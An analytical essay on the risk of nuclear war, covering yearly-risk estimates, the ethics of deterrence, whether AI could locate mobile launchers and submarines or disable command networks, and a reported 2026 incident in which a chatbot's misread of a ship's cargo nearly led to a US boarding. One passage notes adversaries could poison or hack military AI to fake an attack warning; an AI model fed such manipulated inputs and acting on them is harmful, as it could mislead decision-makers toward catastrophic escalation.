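It is a good record for the lowest level, where officers had plenty of practice. It is much weaker evidence about the top level, because leaders have hardly ever had to decide whether to launch on a warning that seemed genuine. The nearest case came in 1995, when Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American attack and activated the "nuclear suitcases" its leaders would use to order a launch. The thousand alarms also happened in years without a crisis like that of 1962. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times both countries want confirmation from both satellites and radar before they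 consider launching, but that in a crisis they may accept a warning from either system alone. If so, the safeguards are weaker in a crisis, when leaders most expect an attack.

Avoiding nuclear war can depend on both skill and luck. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) compares deterrence to flying. Good pilots and good design explain why nearly all flights land safely, but planes still crash occasionally, so each safe landing also owes something to luck. Even a supporter of deterrence who gives the safeguards full credit still needs to estimate how often they will fail.

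### How small would the risk have to be?

If the chance of a nuclear war is a constant *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 1% a year, this passes 50% after 69 years and reaches 63% in a century. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman applies the same reasoning to a risk of 1 in 500 a year, which comes to about 15% over an 80-year life, close to the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

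Whether such a risk is worth running depends on what deterrence prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that without nuclear deterrence there would be a 2% chance each year of a war that kills 50 million people, or 1 million expected deaths a year. Suppose deterrence cuts that chance to 0.2%, or 100,000 expected deaths a year, but adds some chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion. Deterrence then saves 900,000 expected lives a year before we count the nuclear war, so it reduces total expected deaths only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.09% a year (900,000 divided by 1 billion), or roughly one nuclear war every 1,100 years.

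The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If Mueller is right, and deterrence only cut the chance of a world war from 3% to 1% over 42 years, it saved an expected 24,000 or so lives a year.

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Break-even yearly risk if a world war was likely (2% a year, cut to 0.2%) | Break-even yearly risk if it was unlikely (3% over 42 years, cut to 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.9% | 0.024% |
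| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.0024% |
| 5 billion | 0.018% | 0.0005% |

Nobody knows which row is right. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of a Johns Hopkins study of nuclear risk, Scouras points out that some nuclear wars would kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more. Military planners have mostly studied damage to their targets and know far less about fire, smoke and the collapse of economies. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this.

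The example also ignores that how deadly a war would be can affect how likely it is. As Scouras notes, leaders who expect a less terrible war may be less afraid of starting one. This is a problem for *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017), in which Steward, an Air National Guard officer, defines risk as probability times impact. Since nobody can measure the probability, he argues that the United States should spend more on missile defence, which should reduce the impact by an amount that engineers can estimate. But Schelling worried that a rival might attack before such defences were ready. A defence that cuts deaths in a war by 10% still increases expected deaths if it raises the chance of war by more than about 11%.

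### Why the record cannot settle it

No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but that record is less reassuring than it seems.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.09% | 93% | 9% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The quiet years fit an annual risk of 0.09% better than one of 1%, but only by about two to one. Someone who started out thinking these two figures equally likely should now give the higher one a chance of about a third. The quiet would have to last about 327 years in all to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. The record so far casts serious doubt only on very high risks. At 3.8% a year, there was just a 5% chance of a quiet period this long. That makes 3.8% the usual 95% upper bound, which is more than forty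 times the break-even risk in the example.

Steward likewise writes that we cannot tell from the evidence whether to expect one nuclear war every 100 years or one every 10,000. Crises are no more informative, because there have been so few. He counts three in which nuclear war was a credible danger: Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Kargil in 1999. If each had a 10% chance of turning nuclear, there was still a 73% chance that none would. At 20% each, that chance was about half.

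Critics of deterrence have also sometimes claimed more than the record allows. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a statistical fact that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Waltz enjoyed pointing out that they had not. Snow was wrong to be certain, but it would be equally wrong to treat his failed prediction as proof that the risk is tiny.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

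Since counting wars does not work, some researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, borrowed this method from risk assessments of nuclear power plants and applied it only to wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) found three events in 50 years that could have started such a war, a rate of 6% a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), an account of his original analysis, lists them as the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, which gives a 33% chance that such an event leads to one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for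 the chance that this use leads to full-scale war.

Multiplying the first three steps gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use each year, and the last step lowers the chance of full-scale war to between 0.02% and 0.5%. Hellman compares this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He calls the range a lower bound because it leaves out crises unrelated to Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his inputs are not too high, and the two most uncertain inputs are his own judgments, drawn largely from a single crisis. Scouras recommends that analysts use formal methods to get such numbers from several experts instead of supplying them themselves.

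Hellman answers that an estimate accurate only to within one or two powers of ten can still be useful, since it can distinguish a risk near one in a hundred from one near one in a hundred million. But his estimate is too imprecise to show whether the risk is above or below 0.09%, which falls inside his range.

Barrett and colleagues studied another path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They assumed, for instance, that the chance of a crisis between the two countries is most likely 2% a year but could be anything from 0 to 6%, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range.

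If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, the median estimated risk was 0.9% a year, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe one only in a crisis, the median was 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. The means were higher, at about 2% and 1%, because some runs gave very large risks. The mean is more relevant for calculating expected deaths.

Part of this comes from how the model treats steps that have never gone wrong. The formula that Barrett and colleagues use gives a failure that has not occurred in *n* tries an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next try. After ten alarms that officers handled correctly, the eleventh would have a one-in-twelve chance of going wrong. This avoids treating something as impossible because it has not happened yet, but it can greatly exaggerate the danger when *n* is small. Oddly, if false alarms become rarer, the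 model gives each remaining alarm a higher chance of leading to disaster, because there are fewer successes to count. Barrett and colleagues say that some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the model also leaves out many ways for a war to start. They put more trust in ranges and comparisons than in particular numbers. For example, the median risk falls by about two-thirds if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to check a warning.

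In the largest survey of opinion, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over the period. A sample of the American public said 10%.

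These answers are not directly comparable with the break-even figure, because they concern a war that kills 10 million people, a hundredth as many as in the example. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and others asked a question closer in scale, about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

| Estimate | Outcome | Chance per year |
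|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war that starts with a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.3% to 0.9% (medians) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.11% |
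| 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.05% |

Under the example's assumptions, the experts in the tournament would think deterrence slightly too dangerous, while the superforecasters would think it worth the risk. Neither group's forecasts warrant much confidence on this question. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions that resolve within six months. Their own experts came mainly from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia, with very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but even if the forecast was exactly right, there was an 80% chance of that outcome.

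Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, treats disagreement between forecasters and experts as a rough measure of how uncertain the forecasts are. By that measure they are very uncertain, since the two groups' medians in the 2024 survey differ by a factor of five. Scouras thinks even this uncertainty is worth knowing about, because it undermines the comfortable belief that the risk of a global nuclear war is low.

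Estimates can also change quickly. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the invasion of Ukraine, and would play it once a year for as long as the war went on. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1.2% to 17%. The next three years passed without a nuclear war, but there was a 58% chance of that even if the risk was 17% a year.

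### Who pays?

Matthew Rendall, who teaches politics at the University of Nottingham, argues that the harm from deterrence falls on the wrong people. He calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term he adapts from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. People who burn coal get the energy now, while most of the damage to the climate comes later. Similarly, people who rely on nuclear weapons get a lower risk of conventional war now, while the nuclear war will probably happen after they are dead.

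His argument is strongest if supporters are right that deterrence is fairly safe. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of the war within 50 years is 39%, so people alive today bear a good deal of the risk themselves. At 0.1% a year, the chance is only 5%. Each generation may then judge correctly that deterrence is a good bet for itself, even though one of them will eventually suffer the war.

Rendall argues that the arrangement is unfair to later generations, even though they also enjoy the peace while it lasts. He says a large nuclear war would harm both the generation that fought it and everyone born after it, who would inherit a damaged planet and get little or nothing in return. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who wrote a book on nuclear ethics, objected that our descendants may want liberty as well as life, and that we should not assume they would refuse some risk to keep it. Rendall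 answers that political causes rarely matter for as long as the damage would last, and asks whether we would have wanted the Crusaders to risk a nuclear holocaust over Jerusalem.

Rendall says that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. That follows only if the yearly risk does not keep falling. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that if the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk for all time is less than 5%. Nye concluded that failure is not inevitable in any time frame that matters. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by only 2% a year, the total is about 39%.

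Rendall thinks a fall of a fifth every year is too much to hope for, and the invasion of Ukraine suggests that the risk can also rise. The experts in the 2024 survey believed that six practical policies would together halve the risk of catastrophe, but they gave the two most popular, a secure crisis network and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, only a 15% chance each of going ahead. Halving the risk once would also only delay the problem, since 0.5% a year still compounds to 39% over a century. Scouras objects to compounding a fixed risk over centuries, because the world changes too fast for anyone to project nuclear risk with confidence beyond about a decade. That is a good reason to doubt that war is inevitable, but not to expect the risk to fall.

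Rendall accepts that giving up nuclear weapons might make things worse. Disarmed states would still know how to build the bomb, and in a crisis they might race to rebuild it. Their controls would be hastily improvised, and the state that was ahead would be strongly tempted to attack before its rival caught up. He therefore argues that states without nuclear weapons should not acquire them, and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each.

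Smaller arsenals would limit the damage of a nuclear war, which raises the acceptable risk in the break-even calculation. If they reduced deaths from 1 billion to 100 million and deterred just as well, the acceptable risk would rise tenfold, from 0.09% to 0.9% a year. It is uncertain whether they would deter as well. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, said that some 300 Soviet warheads had deterred the United States, which had about 5,000, from a nuclear attack. But in 1969 Mao Zedong had little confidence that China's small arsenal would stop a Soviet attack. Schelling's missile duel is also an argument against deep cuts, because a country gains more by cheating when arsenals are small.

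The remaining reply is that harm in the distant future should count for less. Economists often discount future costs. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a twentieth of a death today, and a death in 300 years counts for almost nothing. Many philosophers think it is wrong to value people less because they are born later. A milder version discounts only for the chance that humanity will have died out by then for some other reason. The *Stern Review* (2006), a British government report on climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, a death in 300 years still counts for about three-quarters of a death today.

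Discounting doesn't change the break-even risk of 0.09% a year if we count only immediate deaths. The wars that deterrence prevents and the nuclear war that it risks could both happen in any given year, so a discount rate reduces the immediate deaths from both by the same proportion. Discounting matters only for harm that outlasts the war. If that harm were as bad as another 9 billion deaths, and we counted it in full, the break-even risk would fall to 0.009% a year. The weight we give people born after the war can therefore matter as much as a tenfold error in estimating the risk.

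## Could AI make nuclear retaliation fail?

Every calculation so far has assumed that a country can hit back after a nuclear attack. If AI took that ability away, a government might think it could win a nuclear war by striking first, and its rivals would have good reason to worry that it thought so.

In 2006, well before the current interest in AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that mutual assured destruction was ending because a surprise American attack had a good chance of destroying Russia's whole nuclear force. They broadened the claim in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They estimated that a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance by 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. If hardened silos no longer protect missiles well, countries have to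 rely more on hiding them, but better sensors make hiding harder too.

American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes the two scholars as "doubling down" 17 years after their first warning. But their 2006 scenario was a surprise attack on Russia while most of its mobile missiles were in garages and most of its submarines were in port. Russia has since brought new missiles and submarines into service, so the warning may have been right in 2006 but out of date a few years later.

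In the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could let a state escape nuclear retaliation. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, they described three ways a state might do this. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also shoot down whatever the rival launched, or disable the command systems that carry the order to launch.

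### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these trucks in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud cover. To destroy one, an attacker has to spot it, tell it apart from decoys and ordinary trucks, track it, and hit it before it has gone far.

AI should help a good deal with spotting launchers. American satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts probably already produce more data than human analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives its rivals pictures for training image-recognition software. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that drones could watch roads continuously while software combined reports from many kinds of sensor (sensor fusion) in near real time.

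But the launcher keeps moving while the missile is on its way. If the launcher drives at 40 km/h and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km of where the attacker last saw it. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, covering that circle takes about (20/5)², or 16 warheads. Covering a hundred launchers would take 1,600, slightly more than the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States or Russia to deploy.

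If better tracking and closer weapons cut the delay to ten minutes, the attacker needs only about two warheads per truck. If the truck then doubles its speed, the attacker needs about seven. These figures are invented, and they ignore that trucks mostly stay on roads, which helps the attacker. But they show why a few minutes matter so much to both sides, and why a country can use faster trucks to counter excellent tracking software.

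Other countermeasures are just as simple. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and dummy launchers, which give the attacker more to watch and less reason to trust any one sighting. In a war, a country could also attack its rival's satellites and move its launchers while they can't be watched. A country can do all of this without AI as good as its rival's.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which bends and scatters in the ocean and can be masked by noise from waves, animals and ships. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater.

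AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues, such as sonar signals, the small disturbances a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could widen the search. Horowitz doubts that they could make the oceans transparent, because they have little power and communicate poorly underwater, and because deploying enough sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better software.

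Searching such a large area also produces many false alarms. Suppose ten submarines patrol a region that the searcher divides into 100,000 squares, and the software correctly dismisses 99.9% of the empty ones. It still flags about 100 empty squares, or ten for every submarine. Checking the flagged squares again removes random errors, but it won't rule out a decoy that keeps playing a recording of a submarine.

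Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal this way, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. British and Chinese submarines also have to pass through known chokepoints today, and Britain has no other nuclear forces. AI might therefore threaten one country's ability to retaliate long before another's.

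For now, submarines seem to have the advantage over efforts to find them. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon relays a suggestion for what to do if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans. The United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

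### How good does a first strike have to be?

If an attacker has an independent probability *p* of destroying each of *n* hidden launchers, the chance of destroying them all is *p*^*n*.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

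A 95% success rate against 100 launchers would almost certainly fail to prevent retaliation, although it would be superb in almost any other military operation. It is also hard to reach, because the attacker must find each launcher, track it, pass on its location and hit it. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying any one launcher is 96%, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 1.8%.

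Firing two weapons at each launcher makes destroying them all much more likely, but only if the misses have separate causes, such as an engine failure in one weapon. In that case, if each weapon has a 95% chance of success, both miss only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises to 78%. If the first weapon misses because the launcher isn't there, the second will miss as well.

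Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. Against ten launchers, a 95% chance of destroying each one gives a 60% chance of destroying them all. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that South Korea already plans to attack North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and asks what would happen if AI improved South Korea's targeting.

Strategists also disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Most academics think it does, because even a tenth of Russia's warheads would devastate the United States. The American government has long preferred "damage limitation", reasoning that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Winter-Levy notes that technology can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much damage leaders would accept.

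The academics make the stronger case about whether a first strike would be worth it. But damage limitation still matters for crisis stability, because even a partial advantage can make waiting look worse. In the earlier table, the threshold for striking first was 95% with protected forces and 57% with exposed ones. If AI moved each loss halfway from its protected value to its exposed value, the threshold would fall to 79%, even though retaliation would still be terrible.

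### Shooting down the survivors

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track warheads moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help it predict their paths faster and tell warheads from decoys more reliably. It might also help engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors.

The attacker still has most of the advantages. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and missiles can come from unexpected directions or change course in flight. Software has to learn to recognise decoys from examples, and rivals can hide their designs or stage misleading tests to spoil the data. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

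Even a leaky defence can still be frightening when combined with a first strike. Suppose each of 100 launchers carries one warhead and has a 95% chance of being destroyed in a first strike, and the defence has an 80% chance of stopping each surviving warhead. Each launcher then has a 1% chance of getting a warhead through. If these chances are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is 37%, up from 0.6% without the defence. This is why a government may object to a rival's defences even if they could never stop a full attack.

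The superpowers understood this when they limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the treaty as an example of states deliberately keeping themselves vulnerable. The United States left it in 2002. Fearon thinks the withdrawal helped push Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead under any missile defence. He adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, as people already smuggle drugs.

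### Cutting off the order to launch

The table treats the launchers as independent, but they rely on a shared network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links for the order to fire. An attack on that network could stop many of them from firing at once. If a cyberattack had a 30% chance of keeping the order from all 100 launchers, the chance of no immediate retaliation would be at least 30%, even if the attacker had only a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. AI could therefore make the most difference through cyberattack, which Winter-Levy finds the hardest route to judge because so much about these networks is secret.

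The attacker faces serious obstacles. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts, and countries build overlapping networks that run on different frequencies and software. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Fearon expects governments to "air-gap" their systems (physically disconnect them from outside networks) more carefully and to protect radio orders with random codes printed on paper. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before an attacker does.

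A disabled network can usually be restored, and the launchers still exist. So the 30% is only the attacker's chance of gaining time to find and destroy them. Some countries have also planned for losing contact with their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. Suppose a single tracking program guides the whole strike, and it works perfectly 95% of the time but fails completely the other 5%, perhaps because the rival has found a way to disguise its launchers. On average five launchers survive, just as in the table, but the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying all 100 and a 5% chance of destroying none. An attacker that doesn't know whether its failures are independent can't tell whether a few launchers will probably survive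 or whether there is a small chance that all of them will.

### Could a much more capable AI get round these limits?

Fearon asks what even a very capable AI could not do. He compares some arguments about advanced AI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Someone who assumes that AI can do anything physics allows can always answer a countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI. But if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the information. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place in the same way.

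His most persuasive point is that nobody can test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right at the same time while the enemy tried to disrupt them. AI could run better simulations, but there would be no real attacks to check them against. Even if a strike had a 90% chance of success, the president would have no good way to know that the figure was 90% and not 40%.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that combining the sensor data for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic computer could do it in time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Intractability results often concern exact answers in the hardest cases, and approximate answers are good enough for most purposes. But approximate answers are less likely to be enough for a first strike, because the attacker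 needs near perfection and the defender can deliberately create hard cases.

Geist also thinks AI will improve deception, which could cancel out the gains from better sensors. The Modern War Institute imagines fake images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that change their sound to imitate a missile submarine. Both sides in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that mimic the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. Geist warns that the effects of a "deception-dominant world" are hard to predict. A country that can't locate its rival's weapons can't confidently attack them, but it also can't be sure how many there are, which could encourage each side to build more.

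In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) challenges Fearon on different grounds, focusing more on manufacturing than on cleverness. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then produce enough equipment for a disarming strike, and a country with weaker AI could not build countermeasures fast enough.

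This argument is better than one that relies on an implausibly good sensor, because having more sensors could solve some of the problems above. A tenfold fall in costs would let a country watch many more roads and much more ocean. But the defender may not have to match that spending. Nets and dummy trucks are already cheap, and a country that saw its rival covering the sea with sensors would have some time to respond.

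The threatened country would have less warning if the improvement were in software. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without building anything that other countries could see. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt. If it does, there could be a period in which retaliation is unreliable. The attacker's bureaucracy would slow any attempt to exploit such a period, since it would have to turn an untested program into a plan for launching hundreds of nuclear weapons.

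On this evidence, AI is unlikely to let anyone disarm Russia or the United States with confidence. This conclusion is less certain for countries with only a few launchers or submarines, and less certain still if AI improves very quickly. Fearon concludes more broadly that even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He gives the example of North Korea, which the United States has been unable to disarm or coerce despite enormous advantages in wealth and weapons.

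### When fear is enough

A government may act on a mistaken belief that AI has made its nuclear forces vulnerable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that fears of an AI-enabled first strike might be unjustified, but warn that they could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. In the earlier model, a government that thinks its rival can now disarm it will raise its estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival is about to strike.

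According to Horowitz, people often trust a new technology too much at first. If it then disappoints them, they may trust it too little even as it improves, and only experience corrects this. Overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for nuclear weapons, because a government that overestimates its tracking system might gamble on it. Union generals in the American Civil War made the opposite mistake when they were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked.

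Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and says there is little evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear forces. The model also fits poorly with Fearon's point about testing. People learn how far to trust a calculator by using it thousands of times, but no government will practise a disarming strike on a real enemy. Beliefs about AI and counterforce may therefore stay wrong for much longer than beliefs about most other technologies.

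Horowitz's main prediction is that countries confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI. The United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new B-21 bomber, while Russia, which has weaker conventional forces, has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting. The American and Russian examples fit his prediction but support it only weakly, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

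A frightened government can respond by building more weapons. If it wants 20 launchers to survive an attack, it needs 40 when it expects half to survive, but 400 when it fears that AI will leave only 5%. Its rival will see 360 new launchers and may not believe they are for defence. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes how China's build-up has already replaced a two-sided nuclear balance with a more volatile three-sided one. China may have had many reasons for that build-up, which should not be blamed on AI, but fears about AI could give all three countries another reason to expand their arsenals.

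Launch on warning is a cheaper option, in which a government plans to fire its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. This protects the missiles against better tracking and more accurate weapons, but it leaves only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI that made arsenals easier to locate would push all nuclear powers toward launch on warning and force them to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously.

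A government that fears for its command system may also authorize lower-ranking officers to launch without new orders, or have a machine give them that authority. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, it would have given local commanders launch authority if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff. In 2022, North Korea announced that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based response system because new missiles leave so little time to react.

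Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also raises the risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch. Suppose 50 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. The total risk would be about 0.05% a year. If any such launch led to a war that killed a billion people, the risk from delegation alone would be more than half of the 0.09% at which deterrence broke even in the earlier example.

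Some ways of protecting an arsenal carry much less of this danger. Quieter submarines, dummy launchers and backup radio links make retaliation more likely to succeed without reducing the time anyone has to think or giving more people the power to launch. Making missile trucks drive faster carries a risk somewhere in between, because a truck carrying a nuclear missile can crash. Governments can also avoid frightening each other needlessly. Lalwani and the Modern War Institute advise American officials to be careful about boasting that AI will produce wonder weapons, because a rival may start building more missiles long before anyone knows whether the boast was true.

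## Could AI in warning and command start a war nobody wants?

A government can also start a nuclear war by mistake, believing that it is responding to an attack or only slightly raising the pressure. Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows beyond what either side intended. AI could contribute to this even if no one connects it to a nuclear weapon. It could produce a false alarm or leave leaders less time to check one, or people could trust it too much. Automated forces on two sides could provoke each other, or do something that a rival mistakes for a deliberate act.

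### Most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a detector catches 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. Over a million days, there would be about one real attack and about 100 false alarms. Even with such an accurate detector, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

An officer who knows that the detector catches 99.9% of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99.9% likely to be real. That conclusion ignores the base rate, which is how often attacks occur. The base rate rises in a crisis, so the same alarm is then more likely to be real.

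| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, if one quiet day in 10,000 brings a false alarm | Alarm is real, if one quiet day in a million does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

An alarm that is 91% likely to be real is above the earlier threshold for striking first with exposed forces (57%) but below the one with protected forces (95%). Leaders have to guess the figures in the first column because no instrument measures them, and frightened leaders will probably guess high.

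The usual protection is a second sensor of a different kind. If both sensors have the error rates of the first detector and their errors are independent, an alarm from both is real 99% of the time, even in calm conditions. But if a tenth of the false alarms on one sensor also appear on the other, the share of joint alarms that are real falls to about 9%. This is a reason to worry about software that merges satellite and radar data, because one flaw in it could make both sources appear to confirm an attack.

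Someone might also cause an error on purpose. In 2018, many of the experts RAND consulted worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight might gain a good deal from making a nuclear power believe that missiles were on their way. A rival planning its own attack would rarely gain from such a false alarm, because it would want to hide the attack.

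### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

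The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. American forces moved to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned how the analyst had produced the report, and stopped the operation.

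This account comes entirely from people CNN did not name. Four described the move to intercept the ship, two said personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) adds that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either.

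Accounts based on CNN's story also differ on who combined public information with secret signals intelligence. According to Israel National News, the chatbot did. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of the two. Either way, a reader of the finished report might have thought that two kinds of intelligence agreed, when a single chatbot had interpreted both.

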